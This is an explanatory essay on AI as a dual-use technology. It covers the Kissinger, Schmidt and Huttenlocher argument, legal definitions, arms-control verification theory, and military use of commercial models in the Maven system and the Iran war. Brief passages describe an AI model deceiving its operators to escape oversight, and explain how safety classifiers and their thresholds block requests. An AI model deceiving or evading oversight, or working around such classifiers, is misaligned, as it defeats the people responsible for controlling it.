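# AI as a dual-use technology: how it spreads, how much harm it can do, and what this means between states

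## The claim that AI combines three dangerous properties

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a computer program. It is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a system that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help an intelligence service find flaws in an enemy's. Governments rarely worry about dual use alone, since armies also use roads, radios and tinned food. Strategists are interested in AI because it may also spread easily and do serious damage, and states might not be able to control a technology with all three properties in the ways they have controlled other dangerous inventions.

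Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher turned this worry into an argument in *The Age of AI* (2021). Kissinger had been US secretary of state, Schmidt had run Google, and Huttenlocher headed the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The core of the argument takes up about two pages of a book largely about philosophy and society, but writers on defence have adopted it. Bowne's doctoral thesis on how the Pentagon buys AI, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), repeats it almost unchanged to explain why AI differs from other technologies.

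### The argument and its examples

Kissinger and colleagues name three qualities that have traditionally helped to keep military and civilian technology separate. *Technological differentiation* means that a technology is either purely military or purely civilian. *Concentrated control* means that a government can easily manage the technology, whereas other technologies spread beyond its control. *Magnitude of effect* is the technology's destructive potential, which works as a safeguard only when it is small.

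The examples Kissinger and colleagues give suggest that lacking any one of the three properties is enough of a safeguard. Railways carried goods to market and soldiers to battle but, in their view, had no destructive potential. Nuclear technology often has both civilian and military uses and can destroy on an enormous scale, but it depends on complicated infrastructure, which lets governments keep fairly secure control of it. Hunting rifles are common and useful to both soldiers and civilians, but nobody holding one can do strategic damage, meaning damage large enough to change what a state can do or must fear.

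| Technology | Civilian and military uses? | Spreads beyond government control? | Destructive on a strategic scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear technology | Often | No | Yes |
| Hunting rifle | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI, according to the argument | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All of the historical examples are dual-use, so none of them shows how a dangerous technology is easier to restrict when it has no civilian use. A nerve agent such as sarin would have shown this, because a government can ban it outright, since no farm or hospital needs it.

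The railway example also sets a standard for the claim that AI is destructive. Railways let nineteenth-century states move and feed much larger armies, and in that sense they made wars more destructive. They had no destructive potential only if one counts the damage a technology does itself and leaves out the damage it helps others do. By that standard, an AI system that schedules supply trains has no destructive potential either, but one that breaks into a power company's network and shuts it down does. The claim therefore has to rest on cases like the break-in, where the system does the damage or designs the thing that does it.

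With its steps numbered, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Premise.* Any one of three safeguards is enough to keep a technology manageable for states: separate military and civilian forms, concentrated control, or limited effect.
2. *Premise.* AI is dual-use, so it has no separate military form.
3. *Premise.* AI spreads easily, so governments cannot concentrate control over it.
4. *Premise.* AI can do damage on a strategic scale, so its effect is not limited.
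5. *Conclusion from 2, 3 and 4.* AI has none of the three safeguards.
6. *Premise.* Every earlier technology had at least one of them.
7. *Conclusion from 5 and 6.* AI is the first technology to lack all three, and states have no tested method for managing it.

The argument has a gap because premise 1 makes each safeguard sufficient but not necessary. Even if AI has none of the three, governments may find another way to live with it, such as better defences or a shared fear of the consequences. AI could also have the three dangerous properties (5) without being the first technology to have them (7). Joshua Huminski, reviewing the book in Diplomatic Courier's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2021), says without qualification that no previous technology has embodied all three. Kissinger and colleagues also use a more cautious phrase, a "relatively unique constellation of qualities", which leaves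 room for predecessors. A government deciding what to do about AI needs above all to know whether premises 2, 3 and 4 are true, even if AI is not the first such technology.

### Models, weights and compute

How easily AI spreads depends on what an AI system consists of. The systems discussed here are *models*. A model's behaviour comes mostly from its *weights*, which are numbers it has learned from data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. During training, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the results fall short and adjusts the weights slightly. A user can then give the finished model a new case, and the model processes it using its existing weights, a step engineers call inference.

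A search for antibiotics shows the two stages. *Henry Kissinger on the Promise and Threats of AI* (Laurence Siegel, Advisor Perspectives, 2023) retells it from the book. Researchers first trained a model on 2,000 known molecules, and it learned how a molecule's structure relates to its ability to stop bacteria growing. They then had it search a library of 61,000 molecules for one that would be effective, non-toxic and unlike existing antibiotics. Only one molecule met all three criteria, and the researchers named it halicin.

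Training is the expensive stage. It takes large amounts of *compute*, the processing power that mostly comes from specialised chips, and *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, take the most. Training produces a file containing the model's weights. GPT-3, the best-known language model when Kissinger and colleagues were writing, had on the order of a hundred billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and suitable machines can run the model without repeating the training.

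Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access, so that they can watch how customers use the model and cut off those who misuse it. Others publish the weights as an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify. These developers cannot take the model back or enforce limits on its use, because the copies are on other people's computers. If someone stole the file from a developer's servers, the result would be much the same, except that fewer people might have a copy.

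### AI as a technology of cyberspace

These facts place AI among the technologies of cyberspace. Kissinger and colleagues describe AI as "no more than lines of code" and infer that governments will struggle to control it through infrastructure, since most algorithms run on single computers or small networks. Today's frontier models are among the "noteworthy exceptions" they allow for, because running one takes a server full of specialised chips and serving millions of users takes data centres. Still, a copy of a model costs almost nothing to make and can cross a border as fast as any other file, whereas a reactor or a centrifuge hall has to stay where it was built.

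AI can also be used to attack or defend the networks through which it spreads. Almost all large programs contain *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is the code or method that uses one. In June 2001, for example, eEye Digital Security published a vulnerability it had found in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Less than four weeks later the Code Red worm appeared, a program that carried an exploit for this flaw and copied itself from one web server to the next. The exploit worked at any distance, on any server where the flaw had not been repaired. A model that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits automates the skilled part of such an attack, but it can also help the software's owner find and repair the flaw first.

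The more connected a society is, the more of it an attacker can reach. Kissinger and colleagues describe a paradox of the digital age in which a society becomes more vulnerable as its digital capacity grows, and they mention hospitals, airlines, financial markets and election systems. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, an essay on their book, Gardels adds that attackers can strike through civilian networks from untraceable addresses, whereas Cold War rivals could locate and count each other's missile silos and warheads. These points only partly support premise 4, because they explain how software could do damage on a national scale but do not establish that AI-enabled attacks have done so or soon will.

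AI takes far more hardware to develop than most other software. One person with a laptop can write a worm, whereas the developer of a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, which few firms can make and which fill whole buildings. Huminski's paraphrase of premise 3, that AI is "easily developed and deployed", therefore goes too far. Kissinger and colleagues themselves write that computing requirements limit the development of more advanced AI, and their claim about copying applies to models "once trained". *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes the same distinction in economic terms, arguing that use spreads quickly to everyone while economies of scale keep production concentrated. It contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are available.

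Weapons that use AI show a similar division. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, observes that the software of autonomous weapons spreads easily through copying, but that building enough drones or other machines for a swarm may take the resources of larger actors. A state that wants to slow the spread of such weapons can therefore target their manufacture, even if it has little control over the code.

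The scarcity of hardware points to the weakest part of the argument, which is that premises 2, 3 and 4 must all be true of the same model at the same time. "AI" covers everything from spam filters to frontier models, so showing that some AI spreads freely and that some AI is dangerous does not show that any dangerous AI spreads freely. A small program that runs on any laptop may be too weak to concern military planners. A frontier model may be strong enough, but if its developer guards the weights, control over it is concentrated, somewhat as it is for nuclear technology. Conclusion 5 holds for the most capable models only if their weights leak, their developers publish them, or others can soon build something as good. Much therefore depends on how long a capability stays at the frontier before it appears in a model that anyone can download.

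### Testing the claim to be first

When Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Facebook, read the prediction in *The Age of AI* that AI would transform all realms of human experience, he replied with a list of earlier technologies he considered comparable, including fire, writing, gunpowder and aviation, Advisor Perspectives reports. LeCun was not discussing the three properties, but premise 6 can also be tested by looking for earlier cases. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology as technologies with prominent dual-use concerns, and asks what unique challenges "if any" AI poses. Cryptography spreads as easily as AI but destroys nothing by itself, and nuclear technology does not spread easily. Of the four, biological engineering is the hardest to dismiss as an earlier case.

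Biotechnology is dual-use because the methods that serve vaccine research can also help someone make a more dangerous pathogen. Its destructive potential is at least as great as any that people have ascribed to AI. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* holds that advancing biotechnology poses extreme risks even without AI, because pathogens infect, replicate and spread, often before anyone detects them. It is less clear that biotechnology spreads easily in the sense of premise 3, which concerns the spread of a capability from one holder to another rather than the spread of a virus. Genetic sequences travel as data, much as model weights do, but turning a sequence into a weapon requires growing the organism, which takes materials, a laboratory and hands-on skill. This makes biotechnology harder to copy than a model, although it leaves governments with less physical equipment to control than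 uranium enrichment does. Trager counts synthetic biology, along with autonomous weapons, among the dangerous technologies that governments have been ineffectual at regulating.

Biological weapons also bear on the gap in the argument. States agreed to ban them, Trager argues, because some powerful countries thought them less effective than other weapons they had. Low military usefulness is not one of the three safeguards, but it seems to have provided some of the same protection, which AI is unlikely to have.

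Malware, meaning software written to do harm, raises a different difficulty for premise 6, since it clearly spreads and can now be destructive as well. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through corporate networks in many countries within hours and left the computers it infected unusable. This rules out an answer that was still available in the early 2000s, that malware was not destructive enough. An article in E-Commerce Times, written after the outbreaks of August 2003, noted that worms had either spread rapidly or carried a destructive payload, but that none had done both equally well. SQL Slammer and SoBig.F had spread rapidly, while Magistr, which did far more damage to the machines it reached, had spread less widely.

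A better answer is that malware is dual-use but has few civilian uses. Security testers use exploits to check their clients' defences, and armies use them to attack, but a government could outlaw nearly all malware without harming its hospitals or factories, which it could not do with AI. An exploit also depends on a particular flaw, so it stops working on each machine whose owner installs the repair. A model that can find flaws remains useful after the repair because it can look for others.

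The best general reply to both cases is that AI adds to the power of other technologies, including these. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) concedes that multi-use technologies are nothing new. It compares AI with flight, which has many civilian and military uses but does not multiply the power of all existing technologies as AI does. On this view, biotechnology and malware are poor counterexamples because AI may make both easier to use. For example, a model that explains laboratory technique lowers the barrier that has kept pathogens out of most people's reach.

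The reply is weaker than it seems, because electricity and the computer also improved almost everything they touched. Electricity is not a counterexample to premise 6, since it does not spread by copying. Computing is a harder case, because software was dual-use, easy to copy and capable of wrecking networked systems well before anyone trained a frontier model. AI looks like the most powerful technology of this kind so far, but it differs from the others only in degree. It is useful in more fields than malware and easier to copy than a laboratory. Premise 6 is therefore defensible in its cautious form, with "relatively unique" in place of "first".

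That weaker form is more useful in practice because it leaves states with precedents to learn from. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Schmidt co-wrote four years after the book, looks for methods, including deterrence, in the handling of "previous potentially catastrophic dual-use technology". The choice of precedent matters because deterrence grew up around nuclear weapons, which states could count and whose materials they could guard. AI spreads more like biotechnology and malware, which governments have had much less success in controlling.

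## What "dual-use" means and where AI fits

Few people dispute premise 2 of Kissinger and colleagues' argument, that AI is dual-use, but export lawyers, biologists and AI regulators use the term in different senses. A technology can be dual-use in one sense but not in another. The label is also a poor guide to how hard a technology is to control, since it applies to both lorries and nuclear reactors.

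### Competing definitions

Export law distinguishes civilian from military use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one that has "civil applications as well as terrorism and military" applications, or ones related to weapons of mass destruction. Because it mentions terrorism, the definition covers use by non-state actors as well as states. The rules also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones, so "dual-use" describes much of what they control but not all of it.

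The European Union (2021) defines dual-use items in Regulation 2021/821 as those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", and expressly includes software and technology. The definition also covers anything that could help someone design, make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, according to Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*. Read literally, it covers lorries and tinned food, so the regulation relies on a list. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *dual use export controls*, exporters need permission to sell listed goods, which include computers, lasers and navigation equipment. They also need it for unlisted goods if the buyer intends them for uses such as a chemical weapon or military use in a country under an arms embargo.

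Biologists apply the term to research and contrast benefit with harm. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, quotes a 2012 US policy that defined "dual use research of concern" as life-sciences research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply, posing a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The 2024 version, which Texas Tech University's *Research Subject to Category 1 Oversight* reproduces, refers to misuse "with no, or only minor, modification". Neither version requires a military user, so a vaccine researcher's finding counts if one hostile laboratory worker could use it to start an outbreak.

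President Biden's executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), introduced the "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data without human labels.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, which are essentially its weights.
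- It was applicable in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still qualified if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, presumably because the capability remains if the safeguards fail. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His own order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, introduced a different category, the "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this category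 depends on a model's cyber capabilities. The order leaves the threshold to a classified testing process.

These definitions classify some real systems differently. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes a drug-discovery model that identified 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. The export definition covers this model because a pharmaceutical firm and a chemical weapons programme could both use it. The 2023 order did not cover it because the model was trained on molecular data and was far too small.

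A computer-generated design for a new pathogen, by contrast, fits the wording of the 2012 life-sciences definition, which includes knowledge and information. In July 2026, however, the US government replaced its dual-use research policy with one on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which bars federal funding for work that would make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. According to the CITI Program, a provider of research training, the new policy does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves a restricted foreign institution. Its other restrictions apply once researchers plan to create or modify the organism itself. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will set up a group to monitor developments in AI for biology.

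The 2023 order covered a danger that the other definitions miss. A model that deceives its operators and escapes their oversight could do harm even if no army uses it and no researcher misapplies it.

Only the civil-military sense of "dual-use" is necessary for premise 2, because the safeguard it rules out is a separate military form of AI. The definitions from biology and the 2023 order already include a judgement that the technology could do serious harm, so using them to show that AI is dual-use partly assumes premise 4, that AI can do damage on a strategic scale. The term "dual-use foundation model" can also mislead on this point. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications advisory agency, used it interchangeably with "foundation model" in a report, while noting that not all foundation models necessarily have dual-use capabilities. Nearly all foundation models do have such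 capabilities in the civil-military sense.

### Dual-use and general-purpose technologies

A *general-purpose technology* is used throughout the economy and improves many other technologies. Enriched uranium is dual-use, since it can fuel a power station or a bomb, but it has few other uses and is not general-purpose. Electricity is both dual-use and general-purpose. Almost any general-purpose technology will also be dual-use, because armies, like the rest of the economy, move goods, repair machines, treat the sick and keep accounts.

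In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe examine how electricity changed armed forces. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly but after long delays, and that much of the effect comes indirectly, through a more productive civilian economy. Armies gain most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. Michael Horowitz's earlier *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) similarly describes AI as an enabler, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. The Ploughshares Monitor also calls AI a "system enabler" that people can apply to civilian or military technology, and concludes that this makes arms control harder.

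If AI resembles electricity more than enriched uranium, governments will find it harder to control. A state that wants a uranium bomb needs a known amount of a rare material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses a figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, and its inspectors can weigh what enters and leaves a plant. They could not tell a peaceful country from a dangerous one by measuring its electricity. A government that tried to deny electricity to a rival's army would also have to deny it to the rival's hospitals, and its own exporters would lose sales. It could more easily restrict particular uses, such as electric fences on borders or, for AI, weapons that choose their own targets.

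Comparing AI to electricity rather than to nuclear weapons also changes what it means to be ahead. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and its rivals notice the first test. Electrification took decades, and a country that invented a better generator gained little until its factories bought it and its engineers learned to use it. If AI spreads the way electricity did, a lead of a few months in the best model matters less than how widely a country's firms and armed forces use AI.

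The analogy with electricity is weakest for frontier models, because they can supply expertise. A model that can find vulnerabilities gives that skill to everyone who runs it, and they don't have to rebuild a factory first. Training such a model also requires scarce chips, which governments can monitor somewhat as they monitor uranium. AI as a whole may therefore spread and bring benefits as electricity did, while a few models deserve the attention that states give to dangerous materials.

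### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no label with two dimensions that vary across technologies.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical properties, how its makers develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. Warships are easy to distinguish because they have heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lack. *Integration* is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's range of uses and cost per unit, which they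 borrow from economists' work on general-purpose technologies.

In their theory, each party to an arms agreement must be able to detect cheating by the others, but no party will accept checks that expose its other secrets. Distinguishability determines how closely the parties have to look. A satellite photograph may be enough if a forbidden weapon is unlike anything civilian, but if it looks the same as a permitted civilian product, inspectors have to enter the building, open the equipment and ask what it is for.

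Rockets show the difference this makes. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so American negotiators wanted inspectors at both civilian and military sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had diverged. Military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed limits on missiles in the SALT talks.

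The more a technology is integrated into a state's military and economy, the more inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. Suppose two states ban armed drones and let each other inspect civilian drone factories. Inspectors would see whether anyone was fitting weapons. They would also see how the factory makes its batteries and flight controls, which other military drones may share, and how many aircraft it could produce in a war. A rival could use that knowledge to choose targets or copy a commercial product. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn much less about the host's tanks, aircraft or other industries, because nuclear technology is largely confined to a few specialised sites.

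Combining the two dimensions gives four situations:

| | **Few uses (low integration)** | **Many uses (high integration)** |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Little inspection needed, and little to lose from it. *Example: long-range rockets after 1970* | Inspection could expose secrets, but states can often do without it. *Example: warships* |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Close inspection needed, but states can tolerate it. *Example: nuclear technology* | Close inspection needed, but it would expose too much. *Example: cyber weapons* |

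Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone" for arms control. To test the theory, they compiled a dataset of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. They split a technology into periods if its character changed over time, which produced 29 cases. Two fall in the top-left cell, six in the bottom-left, sixteen in the top-right and five in the dead zone.

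The cases mostly fit. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on intrusive inspections, which states accepted. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would spy for the Soviet Union, but their concern was limited to the country's nuclear industry. The dead zone contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only notable arms control agreement in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective means of checking compliance.

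Space technology entered the dead zone during the Cold War. Early satellites had narrow, recognisable purposes, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it, and armies and companies depended on satellites for many tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it was harmless.

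These changes over time are better evidence than the totals. One cell has only two cases and another has five, and the same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes, so their choices could partly explain the pattern across cells. It is also hard to rule out other explanations, such as that a state that believes it is ahead may refuse a treaty however easy it would be to verify. In the cyber case, Vaynman and Volpe record that Russia repeatedly proposed disarmament treaties at the United Nations and that the United States consistently opposed them. When one technology's character changes and agreements start or stop soon afterwards, its military importance is less likely to be the cause, though relations between the superpowers also changed in those years.

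In a careful choice that bears on AI, Vaynman and Volpe left electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers out of their dataset because these are not weapons, although they would have coded all three as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Including them would have added several apparent successes for the theory, but states never had much reason to ban electricity.

### Models, training clusters and drones

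AI is not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone. AI models fit there most clearly, because their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart on all four of Vaynman and Volpe's measures. Nobody can read an owner's purpose from a model's weights. An army's model and a bank's may come from the same training run and work on the same kind of server. A user can quickly convert a model to a new task by giving it new instructions, connecting it to other software or training it briefly on examples. Civilian integration is already high, and armed forces are adopting the same models for many kinds of work. Testing a model could show an inspector its abilities but not how its owner uses it. Thorough testing might also require enough access to copy the model or learn its weaknesses.

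A large training cluster, the set of linked chips on which a developer trains a model, is easy to find because it draws as much power as a town and needs cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. But distinguishability depends on whether an inspector can tell what the cluster is for. A cluster training a translation model looks the same from outside as one training a model to pick out targets, and the same cluster may do both in one month. An inspector who went inside would find the developer's most valuable trade secrets and perhaps other customers' data. If an agreement bans only military training, clusters therefore belong in the dead zone too, which matches the coding of high-performance computers. An agreement that limited all training above a certain size would be easier to monitor, because inspectors would not need to know what the training was for.

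Civilian and military drones have become harder to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe code them as easy to distinguish from 1982 to 2006, because hardly any civilian drones existed and military models such as the American Predator needed forward bases and dedicated data links. The US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence in 2006 and had issued more than 1.1 million by 2019. Civilian and military drones began to share parts, designs and tasks. A 1987 export agreement restricted drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but by 2012 it covered only 7 per cent of the systems available.

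The largest military drones are still recognisable by their size, endurance and support equipment, but a small one may differ from a farmer's drone only in what it carries. AI makes the payload a less useful clue, because a drone's most important military feature can be its software. A program that keeps a camera pointed at a moving cyclist solves much of the problem of steering an explosive towards a moving vehicle, and an inspector who examined only the airframe could not tell which task a drone was programmed for.

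For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should restrict behaviour instead of possession. A government might promise not to attack hospitals' networks but keep the tools to do so. Other states can then watch for attacks without inspecting anyone's software, but they learn of a violation only after the damage.

### A request to repair code

In cyber security, it can be hard to tell from a model's output what it will be used for. Suppose someone gives a model the source code of a program that opens image files and asks it to find and fix the flaws. The model reports that the program copies data from a file into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the data will fit. It then adds the missing check and writes a test file that crashes the old version but not the new one.

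The program's maintainer needs the report to understand the fault, the repair to remove it, and the test to make sure it does not return. An intruder can use all three. The report shows where the program is weak, the test file confirms it, and anyone who compares the repair with the old code can see what was wrong. Computers remain exposed until their owners install the new version, as unrepaired web servers were to the Code Red worm.

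The difference therefore lies in who is asking and what they do next, and the model's developer cannot easily establish either. Ownership of the code is a poor guide, because anyone may legitimately examine open-source software, and companies often test products they have bought. An intruder can also claim to be the maintainer. The developer cannot see whether the person then publishes a repair or breaks into a network, because that happens on other computers.

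Security workers have long faced this problem. Vaynman and Volpe mention Nmap, a free program that both attackers and defenders use to scan networks for weaknesses. They cite an estimate that the market for testing networks with such tools was worth one to two billion dollars in 2021. A rule that treated every attack tool as evidence of an attack would implicate much of this industry.

Some requests reveal more about a user's intent than others. Someone who asks for a software flaw to be repaired probably wants to defend the program, though an intruder can ask for the same thing. A request to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable is more ambiguous, since maintainers often need proof before they prioritize a repair. A request to combine several exploits into a working attack on a named company's network is harder to explain innocently, but a tester hired by the company might still make it.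 The AI developer has to decide where in this range the model should start refusing, usually with only the conversation as evidence.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

Developers limit harmful uses partly by training the model to decline dangerous requests. Many also add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and estimate how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. The developer chooses how high that estimate must be for the classifier to block the model's answer.

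Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company made this choice for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, including requests to find vulnerabilities, which a defender might well make. Finally, they block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate some users.

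A wide margin means blocking many more harmless requests. The figures in this example are invented, but the pattern is general. Suppose a model receives a million requests about software, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A lenient classifier blocks 90 per cent of the attackers' requests and 0.2 per cent of the harmless ones, or 900 harmful and 1,998 harmless requests. A stricter setting raises these rates to 99 per cent and 2 per cent, so it blocks 990 harmful and 19,980 harmless requests. The stricter setting therefore stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks 17,982 more harmless ones, about 200 for each additional harmful request. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage one of those 90 requests could do.

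Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even an accurate classifier blocks mostly innocent users. At the stricter setting, about 95 per cent of blocked requests are harmless. This mainly affects people who work with vulnerabilities, because their questions look most like an attacker's, but it can also affect ordinary programmers. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a US government order had briefly taken it offline, it added a classifier that flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users are told when a request is blocked, and an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

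Anthropic also sets limits according to who the customer is. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The company offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Because it can check an organisation before giving it access, it can establish who is asking more directly than any classifier can. The shared model also shows why the 2023 order disregarded safeguards in its definition, since the two products have the same underlying capabilities and differ only in their controls.

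Letting only selected customers use a stronger model helps defenders the developer knows, and large companies are easier to check than individuals. A volunteer who maintains a small software library used in thousands of commercial products may need that model as much as a bank does, but has no security department to vouch for the request. Meanwhile, an intruder who runs an open-weight model can leave out such classifiers.

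## How commercial AI enters war and intelligence work

AI developers have to decide whether to serve armed forces and intelligence services. These organizations can buy access to a model, adapt a commercial product such as a camera drone, or download an open-weight model. A developer has the most influence over how its technology is used when it makes a sale, because it can write conditions into the contract, and almost none when a model is downloaded. Much of the argument about military AI since 2024 has been about how much influence developers should have over its use.

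### The reversal of the Cold War pattern

During the Cold War, technology often moved from the armed forces to the civilian market. The Pentagon paid for the GPS satellites that later benefited drivers and phone makers. The US government also bought most of the first integrated circuits, for missiles and spacecraft, at prices no radio manufacturer would have paid. A government that funds a technology this early can set its specifications, keep it secret and decide when civilians may have it.

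The Ploughshares Monitor observes that most of the interesting advances in AI happen in commercial firms and that armies adapt them afterwards. The main reason is the size of the market. A general-purpose model has customers in every industry, so its developer can spread the cost of training across them. An army that wanted its own frontier model would have to bear the whole cost, compete with commercial firms for engineers and start again when the model fell behind. Buying is cheaper, but it makes the army depend on a supplier with other customers and its own policies.

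Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, mixes the two patterns because it is a defence programme that uses a good deal of commercial technology. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and how the data company Palantir took over. Palantir built the resulting software on a platform that police forces and private companies also use. In November 2024, it announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks.

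### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System gathers satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and documents, and shows them on one map. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a box around each possible target. An operator can select one, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

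The system's main benefit is that fewer people can do the work faster. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what it could have managed before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first-day average of about one target every 86 seconds does not measure how long anyone spent checking each one, because some targets had been on American lists for years and many reviewers could work at once.

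Claude was part of Maven when the war began, but accounts differ on what it did there. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that it scanned and summarised documents, and that language models were far from making targeting decisions. Klare describes a combined system that commanders could use to list radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. The Decoder, a technology news site, makes the strongest claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts would be easier to reconcile if a commander typed a request in ordinary language, Claude turned it into a search, and the rest of Maven supplied targets from existing intelligence. The Pentagon has not published enough to show whether the system worked that way.

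Maven is good evidence for premise 2 of Kissinger and colleagues' argument, that AI is dual-use, because it uses Claude to summarise documents, as banks and law firms do. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, that AI can do strategic damage. Missiles did the damage in Iran, and the software played a supporting role by helping officers choose targets faster, much as railways supported armies by carrying soldiers to the front.

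Speed also has an uncertain effect on who wins. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, the head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had reportedly warned that few targets remained on the list. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

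### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Anonymous US officials have told several news organisations that the United States was responsible, but President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Egypt Independent reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released them.

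Most accounts agree that the original error was in American targeting records, which still treated the building as military because it had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had recognised it as a school as early as 2019, but the people who prepared targets did not know. This failure cannot have begun with Claude, which Palantir added to its classified systems about five years later.

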